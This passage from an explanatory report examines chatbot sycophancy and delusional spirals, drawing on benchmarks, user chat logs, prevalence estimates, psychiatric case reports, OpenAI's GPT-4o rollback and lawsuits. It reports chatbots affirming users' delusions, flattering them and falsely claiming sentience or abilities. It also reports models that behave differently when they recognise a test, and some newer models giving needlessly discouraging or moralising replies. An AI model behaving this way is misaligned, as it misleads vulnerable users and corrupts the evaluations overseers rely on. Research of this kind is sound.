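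A better candidate for a shared tendency comes from Spiral-Bench, a test in which a suggestible simulated user talks to a model for 20 turns. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports that when models were asked to state their assumptions about this user along the way, two assumptions grew steadily stronger in every model: that the user wanted emotional support and company, and that the user had information the model lacked. A model that assumes the user has inside knowledge has a reason to defer, and the surveyor, who brought new lottery draws every day, would have looked very much like such a user. However, stated assumptions may not drive a model's replies, and some of the change would be justified if the simulated user really did grow needier.

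### Memory and user profiles

If a product has a memory, a user's earlier conversations may affect a new chat. The benchmarks provide little evidence about this. Moore and colleagues left memory systems out, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, suggests that memory may make models more likely to reinforce delusions but could not test this. Nicholls and colleagues' pasted transcript resembles a perfect memory of one long conversation. A real product may instead store a short summary of the user, which could keep a theory and leave out the doubts about it.

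The effect of a user profile may also depend on the kind of sycophancy. Nicholls and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2025), who distinguish agreement sycophancy, which is open praise and approval, from perspective sycophancy, in which a model mirrors the user's worldview. The two need not occur together. Among the models tested with Lee, GPT-4o expressed the least warmth and only mild praise, yet it readily accepted his delusions as true. A detailed user profile might therefore increase mirroring without adding any praise.

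### Telling the model to disagree

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives the wording of two that researchers placed before the conversation. The milder one is to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and to point out problems gently. The firmer one is to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer merely because the user pushes back. Firm instructions could also make models worse at accepting good evidence, a side effect Ma and colleagues found in some of the models they trained to resist objections.

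How much such an instruction helps depends on how often the model goes along with delusions without it, and on how long the instruction keeps working. A three-quarters reduction could take the rate from 80% of replies to 20%, which would still be a serious problem, or from 8% to 2%.

Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, found that mid-conversation corrections wore off quickly. The experiments paired simulated users with small or inexpensive models, mainly Claude Haiku 5.5. Luthra tried telling the model at the fourth turn to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, and asking it to assess its own behaviour. Each made the model disagree openly, but within a few turns, once the user returned to the subject, models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen were affirming the claims again.

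The models criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so they had the knowledge to object. Luthra suspects that a model repeats its own earlier pattern of agreement, and that a single correction isn't enough to change it. This explanation is untested, and the samples were small, but it fits the chat logs in which Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's consistency with itself makes its earlier errors persist.

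If Luthra is right, a company could have a second copy of the model assess the user's claims at every turn, without seeing the conversation, and return its assessment to the first copy. This might have caught the surveyor's claim that the moon affects the lottery. It would help less with a belief spread over many messages that are each reasonable on their own.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did not go along with Lee's delusions, even without special instruction and after 116 turns in which the chatbot had agreed with him. Their training seems to have had a more lasting effect than a reminder in the middle of a chat. Both results are compatible with all language models tending to continue a conversation the way it has been going. Training can evidently counteract that tendency in some models, at least for delusions as blatant as Lee's.

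### From test scores to real users

Researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface for programmers, while most people use a website or an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports large differences between the two, so the percentages above can't be read as rates for those products. But the audit found a difference between models in the chat interface too, with ChatGPT-5 reinforcing delusions less than ChatGPT-4o.

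Simulated users can behave strangely. In one of the audit's conversations, the user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept typing to ChatGPT-5 while reporting an ambulance ride and arrival at the hospital. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that simulated users are hard to control and tend to lose sight of their goals in long conversations. It also cites work in which models that assist users did significantly worse when the simulated user talked more like a real person. If that also holds for conversations involving delusions, current tests make the models look better than they are.

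Replaying real conversations avoids invented users, but a model that would have objected at the third message may have to take over at the twentieth, after another chatbot has agreed with everything. Researchers therefore can't tell whether an early objection would have changed the user's mind. A model might also recognise the replay as a test. To protect people's privacy, Moore and colleagues replaced names with fictional ones, and some of the replacements were full names with professional titles in the middle of casual chat.

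A model does the grading in *DelusionEval*, using a method that matched human judgments 78% of the time. That is accurate enough to separate 1% from 62%, but not to rank two models a few points apart. The grader was made by OpenAI, whose models scored best. Bias toward OpenAI's models is unlikely to explain their lead, since Nicholls and colleagues' human raters gave an OpenAI model the lowest risk score without knowing which model they were rating.

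The tests also provide much more evidence about missed delusions than about false alarms. Many users who sound deluded in a short excerpt are writing fiction, and a few people with strange theories are right. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0 for romantic interest when it offered to continue a user's love scene "in the same voice", while GPT-5.4 scored 10 for playing the lover. If the user wanted a story, both replies were reasonable. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses matched conversations to separate the effect of a delusion from the effect of the user's distress. A model that challenged every unusual claim would do very well on psychosis-bench but give poor advice, so tests would also need to include users whose unusual claims are true.

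## Chat logs and case reports

Simulated users can't become deluded, so evidence about real delusional spirals has to come from people who have been through one. Some have given researchers their chat logs, others have described their experience in a survey, and psychiatrists have described a few in case reports. Companies have also searched their own users' conversations for signs of delusion.

### The logs of 19 users

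*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. All came from 19 people, and one person supplied almost a third. Some had answered a call for volunteers who had been psychologically harmed by chatbots. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the study can show what delusional conversations contain but not how often conversations become delusional.

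The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples and settled on 28 codes, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing romantic interest. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored the messages from 0 to 10 on each code, and the researchers usually counted a code as present at 7 or above. When they checked 560 messages against human judgments, the model's mistakes were mostly false alarms. Among the 280 messages picked at random, the model marked the code being checked as present in 49, while the human majority did so in 25. The study's percentages may therefore be considerably too high, though the error varies from code to code.

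By this method, over 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, and over 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. Both categories are broad. Sycophancy includes restating what the user has just said, as good listeners also do, and chatbots did this in 36% of their messages. More worryingly, 37.5% of chatbot messages gave the user or the user's ideas some grand significance. The delusional category includes talk of "awakening" and treating the chatbot as a person. Users showed delusional thinking itself in 15.5% of their messages. Mehta and colleagues, who studied nearly the same logs, found that chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of chatbot messages.

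The study has no comparison group. Nobody has coded the logs of 19 equally heavy users who stayed well, and chatbots may tell such users that their ideas are momentous just as often. GPT-4o wrote most of the messages for which the model could be identified, so the figures largely describe one product.

Moore and colleagues also tested whether a message's content predicted how many more messages would follow, controlling for its position in the conversation. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also went on longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, claimed abilities it lacked, or told users that their ideas were very important.

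This finding doesn't show that declarations of love make conversations longer. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, whatever its content. If users who are attached to a chatbot both stay longer and talk more about love, romantic messages will predict long conversations even if they don't prolong them. Moore and colleagues accept that these topics could result from heavy use as well as cause it.

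Co-construction is clearer in the individual logs than in the percentages. One person wrote a screenplay with the chatbot, had it play a recurring character, and fell in love with the character. Another showed the chatbot articles that cast doubt on AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them. A third came to believe in an invention for seeing into the future, based on the chatbot's faulty explanation of physics. That spiral seems to have started when the chatbot made an ordinary error, like the one about the tenant's notice period, and then praised the user for building on it.

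### Who was leading whom

Mehta and colleagues' four-path model predicted the messages significantly better than the rival account, in which chatbots have no influence on users. On average, a chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. They also raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by nearly half, about as much as the user's own earlier delusional messages did. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect had mostly faded after two replies.

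These figures show that one party's messages help predict the other's, but not that they cause them. Suppose the surveyor sleeps less every night and grows more excited about the moon. His messages hint at a cosmic law, and the chatbot picks up the hint and states the law before he does. The chatbot's message then predicts his next one, although lack of sleep may be causing both. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes like this could distort their results. Their findings are evidence against the view that chatbots only echo their users, but they can't rule it out.

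### How common it is

Estimating how often such conversations occur requires a sample that wasn't selected for delusions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality. In a mild case, the chatbot might fail to correct a mistaken statistic. In a severe one, it confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.

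To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard for a study of rare severe cases, because it counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one.

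About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distortion. In about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is higher, because a conversation often ends before the user acts. Most often the chatbot validated something the user already believed, and it seldom invented the falsehood itself. The distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. But the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so a theory that developed over weeks of short chats could have looked harmless in each one.

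OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users whose messages show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions) or mania (a state of extreme energy and elation). The rates look alike, but this one counts users instead of conversations.

| What the study counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
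| Severe potential for distorted beliefs (Sharma and colleagues) | Claude conversations | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief (Sharma and colleagues) | Claude conversations | 0.048% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | ChatGPT users in a given week | 0.07% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | ChatGPT messages | 0.01% |

Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% is the share of conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly, while OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who may be ill, regardless of how the chatbot replied. OpenAI's figure amounts to 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users.

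OpenAI warns that a detector for something so rare will produce false alarms. Their share is unknown, but it could be large. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 users really show such signs, and that the detector finds 16 of them but also wrongly flags 50 of the other 99,980. It would then flag 66 users, close to the 70 that OpenAI's rate implies, and about three quarters of them would be false alarms.

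Even with a perfect detector, the estimate couldn't show whether using ChatGPT contributes to psychosis or mania. Some people in any population this large are psychotic or manic, and the estimate doesn't compare ChatGPT users with similar people who don't use it, or with the same users before they started. It could also miss someone like the surveyor, because OpenAI classes isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, and he might have seemed merely enthusiastic.

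### Satisfied users

Sharma and colleagues also tracked the rate over time in more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They counted distorted beliefs together with two related problems, the chatbot making moral judgments for users and making personal decisions for them. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025.

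The rise took several months, and the researchers don't attribute it to Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic had released shortly before. Users may have started to confide more. Fewer people may also leave feedback about plain mistakes as models make fewer of them, which would increase the share of personal conversations in the data. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

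Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. But their ratings were well below average when they had sent a message the chatbot wrote for them and regretted it. People can regret a message that ended a relationship, but they have no reason to complain about a false theory they still believe. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect over-trust, and training on them could reward it.

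But the effect on training may be smaller than the ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues had a standard reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite such behaviour. Selecting answers this way did not much change how common the behaviour was.

### What psychiatrists have seen

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) was the first clinical report of new-onset psychosis associated with a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes the patient as a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She later went back to the chatbot and relapsed.

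When a rash clears after a patient stops a drug and returns after she resumes it, doctors strongly suspect the drug. This patient's relapse followed a similar sequence, but she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic medication beforehand, so either change could have caused it. Before the first episode she had been short of sleep and was taking a prescription stimulant. The case shows that a person with no previous psychosis can develop delusions while using a chatbot intensively, but not that she would have stayed well without the chatbot.

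*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on part of the patient's chat transcript. The patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. When he told ChatGPT (GPT-4o) about his spiritual awakening, it replied, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." It advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it played down the possibility of mania, even after he had gone to hospital.

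Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the illness. There is better evidence that the chatbot affected his treatment, since he cited its advice when he refused the antipsychotic that emergency doctors had prescribed. He recovered after admission to hospital, with sleep, some medication, therapy and a ban on ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much the ban helped.

His own account describes over-trust. He had used AI reliably at home and at work for years and had come to trust it as a source. That trust may have been justified for work, but he then relied on the chatbot for a subject on which it was dangerously wrong.

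In other cases, it is hard to separate cause from effect. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only later, when medication had helped little. Those evenings can't have started his delusions, although the chatbot may have helped sustain them.

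*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers. The messages began three months before she reached hospital, so in this case the chatbot use came first. But she also arrived with a fever, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, and her doctors investigated physical causes extensively.

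A chatbot can also contribute to psychosis without helping to build a user's delusions. Shah and Morrin cite a patient who became psychotic after swallowing bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. If that account is right, over-trust in bad advice led to the poisoning that caused the psychosis, and a less flattering chatbot might have given the same advice.

Hospital records help show how common AI-related psychosis is, which single case reports cannot do. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that AI-related psychosis was rare in the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases were patients in their first episode of psychosis.

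Such people may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them. They also have no diagnosis yet to explain what is happening to them, which might be why they turn to a chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse. Records are likely to miss cases, since they contain only what patients mention and clinicians write down.

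### Press stories and a survey

Many of the best-known cases come from newspapers. A paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* by Morrin and colleagues collected twenty of them. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarises the recurring themes as spiritual awakening, AI sentience and romantic attachment. The *Lancet Psychiatry* paper proposes a typical course, from first use, through a gradual drift away from shared reality, to acting on the belief.

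Twenty press stories can suggest such a course but can't establish how typical it is, because journalists choose striking cases and rarely report on people who have long conversations with ChatGPT and come to no harm.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger collection of reports, with similar limits. The Human Line Project gathered the 185 reports through its website, about half from users and half from people close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, most often the belief that AI is conscious. Reports of social isolation, broken relationships and lost jobs were common. Among people reporting on themselves, 55% had a psychiatric diagnosis.

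Of the 102 reports with delusions, 50 clearly described the chatbot validating the beliefs. The true number may be higher, because some people filling in the form may not have mentioned it. The reports also don't independently confirm the chat logs, because both collections relied on the Human Line Project and may include some of the same people.

### The amplification spiral

Augustin and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why these conversations escalate, which they call the amplification spiral. It combines three properties of chatbots:

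- Linguistic alignment means that the chatbot picks up the user's words, sentence structure and style. In one study they cite, 16 language models all adapted to a conversation partner in features such as the length of their replies.
- Hyperpersonalised generation means producing new content from the user's own ideas and history. A man in one press case asked ChatGPT to examine a receipt for Chinese food, and it claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend and intelligence agencies.
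- Sycophancy adds approval of the result.

In the surveyor's conversations, the chatbot might start using his phrase "lunar draws", build a formula from the numbers he has collected, and then call the formula a discovery. Using his phrase makes the theory sound familiar, the formula gives him something new to believe, and the praise removes a reason to doubt the theory. He then starts his next message from the expanded theory.

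Each property is well documented separately, but nobody has shown that they work together to cause delusions, and Augustin and colleagues say that the idea needs testing. For instance, it is unknown whether closer linguistic alignment makes delusions more likely. Chatbots also mirror and personalise their replies for millions of people who remain well, so the hypothesis needs to explain why so few users develop delusions. Augustin and colleagues suggest that users' vulnerabilities matter, including a tendency to jump to conclusions in people with existing psychosis and ordinary confirmation bias in others.

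Unlike ontological dissonance, the amplification spiral doesn't depend on the user sensing a partner who isn't there. A company could reduce all three properties, though giving up personalisation would make a chatbot much less useful.

### Influencing machines, old and new

The rival view is that psychosis has always taken its material from the technology of the day. Moore and colleagues mention a description from 1919 of patients who believed an "influencing machine" was acting on them, with invisible wires running to the bed. Later patients believed they were receiving messages from radios, televisions and satellites. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, conclude that chatbots continue this pattern and that "AI psychosis" is a familiar illness in a modern form.

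If chatbots supplied only the content of delusions, they would change what people are deluded about, but not how many people become deluded or how long they stay ill. The frequent belief in AI consciousness fits this account, since a conscious machine is an obvious theme for a delusion today. But it also fits the amplification spiral, because chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs misrepresented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages, whereas the patients' radios broadcast only news and music.

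The two views are closer than they first appear. Carlbring and Andersson accept that a system that replies to its users may change the risk, and that current chatbots often wrongly go along with delusions. Augustin and colleagues leave open whether chatbots have introduced a new mechanism or intensified an old one. More case reports can't settle which view is right. Researchers would need to know whether psychosis has become more common or more persistent among people who use chatbots heavily than among similar people who don't.

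### The same story in different products

Similar accounts involve chatbots from several companies, so a fault specific to one company is unlikely to explain them all. In the survey, 68% of the reports concerned ChatGPT and 8% concerned Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Smaller numbers concerned Gemini, Claude, Grok, Copilot and Replika.

Dialogue itself may not be the cause, because the products also share training that favours answers people like, and many have a memory and a friendly persona. A design fault that several companies shared would produce the same pattern as an unavoidable effect of talking to machines, and so would psychological tendencies that users have in common.

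Counting reports by product doesn't help much either. Morrin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's large share of reports may just reflect its popularity. If one chatbot has ten times as many users as another but only five times as many reports, its users are half as likely to report harm.

The timing of the harms might be more informative, because people could talk to ChatGPT from late 2022, long before most of the reported harms began. In most of the 86 survey reports that gave a date, the harm started between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged an excessively sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and gave ChatGPT a memory across chats that month. This overlap would point to a design fault. However, the survey opened in August 2025, when people could easily recall harms from that spring and summer.

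The Claude data also show a rise in mid-2025. A change to either ChatGPT or Claude can't directly explain what happened to users of the other. The two companies may have made similar mistakes at about the same time, or more people may have begun to use chatbots for personal matters and to talk about the results. Neither dataset can distinguish between these possibilities.

Shah and Morrin's patient gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. The second model may have been safer, but it probably also lacked the long conversation that preceded the prompt.

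Companies have the records needed for a better comparison. Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymised data with independent researchers, including borderline conversations that didn't end in reported harm. These conversations would help supply the comparison group that the 19 logs lack.

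## What happened when companies changed a deployed model

When a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, the users and the interface stay the same, so neither human psychology nor the chat format can explain a sudden change in the replies. Model changes are therefore rough natural experiments. The best-documented ones involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in May 2024.

### The April 2025 update

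OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

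OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the signals' weights can have this effect without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a correction one point above an agreeing answer, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer two points higher. The correction wins by 0.4 points if the main signal has 80% of the weight, but the agreeing answer wins by 0.2 if that share drops to 60%.

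The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about users who rate the answers to their own prompts. But it isn't a clean test, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that several may have contributed to the sycophancy. It is more certain that something in the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic for everyone within two days, and that OpenAI could undo it in about one.

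The rollback only restored GPT-4o's earlier level of agreement, which was already high enough to cause trouble. The withdrawn version was fully live for only a few days, whereas most of the dated reports in the Human Line Project survey put the start of the harm between April and September 2025. For much of that time, ChatGPT users were talking to the restored version. OpenAI published nothing on whether users' beliefs changed when it released or withdrew the update, so the episode is evidence about sycophancy and only indirectly about over-trust.

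### Why the update passed its tests

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that people liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

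Users' approval therefore influenced the product twice, first through the training reward and then through the decision to launch. A corrected reward like the one Shapira and colleagues propose would address only the training. If a company then tests a candid model and an agreeable one on its users and releases whichever they prefer, it may reintroduce the bias it just trained out.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users like the new model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, it also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help with flattery that users grow tired of, but it is doubtful whether it would help with false beliefs. The surveyor was happier with his chatbot in the third week than in the first, and Claude users who seemed to have adopted a distorted belief rated their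 conversations more favourably than average.

### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that the new model was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave over 25% fewer inadequate replies in mental health emergencies. The company removed GPT-4o at the same time, but reversed the decision within 24 hours for paying subscribers only. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the reversal followed overwhelming requests from paying customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some people had grown attached to the model and its people-pleasing manner.

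This is good evidence that a company can lose money, or at least fear losing it, by taking away an agreeable chatbot, but weaker evidence that customers wanted the agreement itself. OpenAI (2026) says customers asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. A novelist halfway through a book might object to losing a familiar tool even if it had never praised her. The people who complained were also self-selected. In experiments, where researchers can choose the participants, people have shown only a moderate preference for sycophantic chatbots.

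OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand because it counts users on the free plan, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Even so, the great majority of paying customers had evidently moved on or had never cared which model they used. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available to programmers, so other companies could still build products on it.

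OpenAI also met some of the demand in its newer models. Feedback about GPT-4o shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users can now select a "Friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". That change could have made the models as willing to accept delusions as GPT-4o was, but GPT-5.2 had the lowest risk score of the five models that Nicholls and colleagues tested with Lee's simulation delusion. OpenAI therefore seems to have restored some of the warmth without restoring that willingness. Users who turn the warmth up may get a different result, because instructions to be warm made models somewhat less accurate in the experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher.

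These events count against the strongest claim about incentives, that companies will never keep a less agreeable product. OpenAI withdrew an update that its test users had liked, and it later retired a model that some customers were still asking for. But the second decision took six months, and OpenAI made it while newspapers and lawyers were paying close attention. A small companion app with little press coverage would face much less pressure to do the same.

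### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing example answers, analysing the model's replies or rating them. OpenAI then published three kinds of before-and-after comparison, shown here for the three subjects it had worked on.

| Subject | Failing replies in ordinary use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable replies in a difficult automated test, August → October |
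|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% → 97% |

The results in the last column deserve the least weight, although they look the most impressive. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score low and almost any different model would have looked better. OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to train the model and track its progress, so a high score partly shows that the model had learned the company's rules. The responses were graded by language models rather than clinicians.

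The clinicians' ratings are more informative, although they don't fit the other figures well. If GPT-5 at first gave 25% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, and the October update cut the rest by 65%, the total reduction should be about 74%, but clinicians found 39%. The calculations used different conversations and definitions of a bad reply, so they needn't agree, but the gap is a reason not to quote the 65% as a general measure of progress. Clinicians also disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of the replies.

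All these figures describe what the chatbot wrote. A user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts may receive an excellent reply and remain just as convinced. OpenAI also did not report whether users became better at judging which of ChatGPT's answers to trust.

A less conspicuous result in the addendum matters more for that question. OpenAI tested both versions on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. From the August version to the October one, correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and false answers rose from 49% to 52%. The update therefore did not reduce errors like the tenant's thirty days, and may have made them slightly more common. A company can greatly improve how its chatbot handles delusions but leave users with about as many ordinary mistakes, and as much reason to doubt it, as before.

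### Newer models

Later measurements show that progress isn't automatic. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy and hallucination had fallen markedly from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. This is a milder, more social form of the risk that Ma and colleagues found when they trained models to resist objections. A surveyor whose chatbot scolds him for his lottery theory may switch to another one.

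Some newer models have got worse in particular respects. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it found some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely addressed them by rewriting the system prompt on its website. Mythos 5.1 had mixed safety results compared with Mythos 5, and Anthropic again found that the system prompt helped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, reports mental health results about the same as those of the previous Opus model.

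These repairs are strong evidence that the way a model is set up for users matters, since a few paragraphs of instructions fixed much of what training had not. But this protection is less secure than protection that comes from training, because programmers who use the same model without the website's system prompt don't get it, and a company can later weaken the instructions without retraining the model.

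Like Anthropic's better results, OpenAI's suggest improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, answers difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, without refusing more harmless ones. Many of those requests came from real use. But safety on difficult requests covers much more than sycophancy, and a model could improve on it by refusing to help with fraud while agreeing with users as often as before. Transluce independently tested 77 versions of models from several companies and found that newer ones respond much better to users in an obvious crisis, though they still sometimes struggle when the user presents suicide as fiction or role-play.

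Developers' tests are also becoming harder to interpret, because models increasingly recognise them as tests. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its automated behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. If a model is more candid when it thinks it is being tested, the published scores will overstate its candour in ordinary use. A company could partly avoid this problem by measuring replies in ordinary use, as OpenAI did in October 2025.

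### Lawsuits over defective design

Courts are also being asked whether companies could have built a safer chatbot. *Fatal deception* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) summarises seven lawsuits that two campaigning legal organisations filed against OpenAI in California in late 2025. The users were aged 17 to 48. Four died by suicide, and the other three cases concern delusions or psychosis. No court had ruled on the allegations when the article appeared in March 2026.

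The complaints present ChatGPT's tendency to agree, its memory and its human-like manner as features that OpenAI chose. Jacob Irwin's complaint alleges that ChatGPT praised his theory of faster-than-light travel as "groundbreaking", and that he later spent 63 days in psychiatric hospital care. Allan Brooks's complaint alleges that he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether he sounded delusional, and that it reassured him. The complaint also quotes ChatGPT recommending a paid subscription if he was serious about continuing his research. If the quotation is accurate, the conversation that sustained his delusion also earned OpenAI money, although that doesn't show that anyone designed it to.

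Bélisle-Pipon goes further and argues that such harms are the foreseeable result of a design that puts engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI's account of the April update supports the narrower claim that the company rewarded answers users liked and looked at usage patterns when deciding whether to launch. The account doesn't list time spent in the app among the training rewards. This distinction matters for the remedy, because a company that stopped trying to maximise engagement could still produce a sycophantic chatbot by training it on users' approval.

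A plaintiff who blames a product's design may have to show that a safer one was feasible. The plaintiffs cite ChatGPT's firm refusal to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics as proof that OpenAI could have made it refuse just as firmly when a life was at risk. This shows that hard limits are possible, but a request for lyrics is easier to recognise than a delusion that grows over three weeks or a question from a suicidal user who gives an innocent reason for asking, as 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey allegedly did.

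Claimants could make a better case from the products themselves. OpenAI improved GPT-5's handling of delusions in the seven weeks between the August and October versions. OpenAI could reply that it lacked the necessary guides and clinical advice that spring, but a competitor's model, Claude Sonnet 4, was on sale by June 2025 and confirmed delusions much less than GPT-4o did in the psychosis-bench test. That is persuasive evidence that a less compliant design was feasible at the time. A claimant would still have to show that such a design would have made a difference to the particular person, which is much harder when illness, drugs or isolation may also have played a part.

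Reducing sycophancy would not address every allegation. Joshua Enneking, who died in August 2025, allegedly asked ChatGPT what would bring a human reviewer into the conversation. According to the complaint, he believed the answer and disclosed his plans to get that review, but nobody intervened. If so, he trusted a false statement about the product, which a chatbot could have made without being sycophantic.

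## Which experiments would tell an inherent effect from a design flaw

OpenAI's figures cover only its chatbot's replies, so researchers would need to design studies to test whether such changes also correct users' beliefs. Each of the four senses of "inherent" implies a different result.

### What each position predicts

| Supposed source of over-trust | What should happen | What would refute it |
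|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with a machine | Users of a candid, plain, impersonal chatbot still believe more of its errors than people who read the same words on a page | Both groups believe the errors about equally often |
| Training | Chatbots that differ only in their reward data differ in how many of their errors users believe | Users over-trust both chatbots equally |
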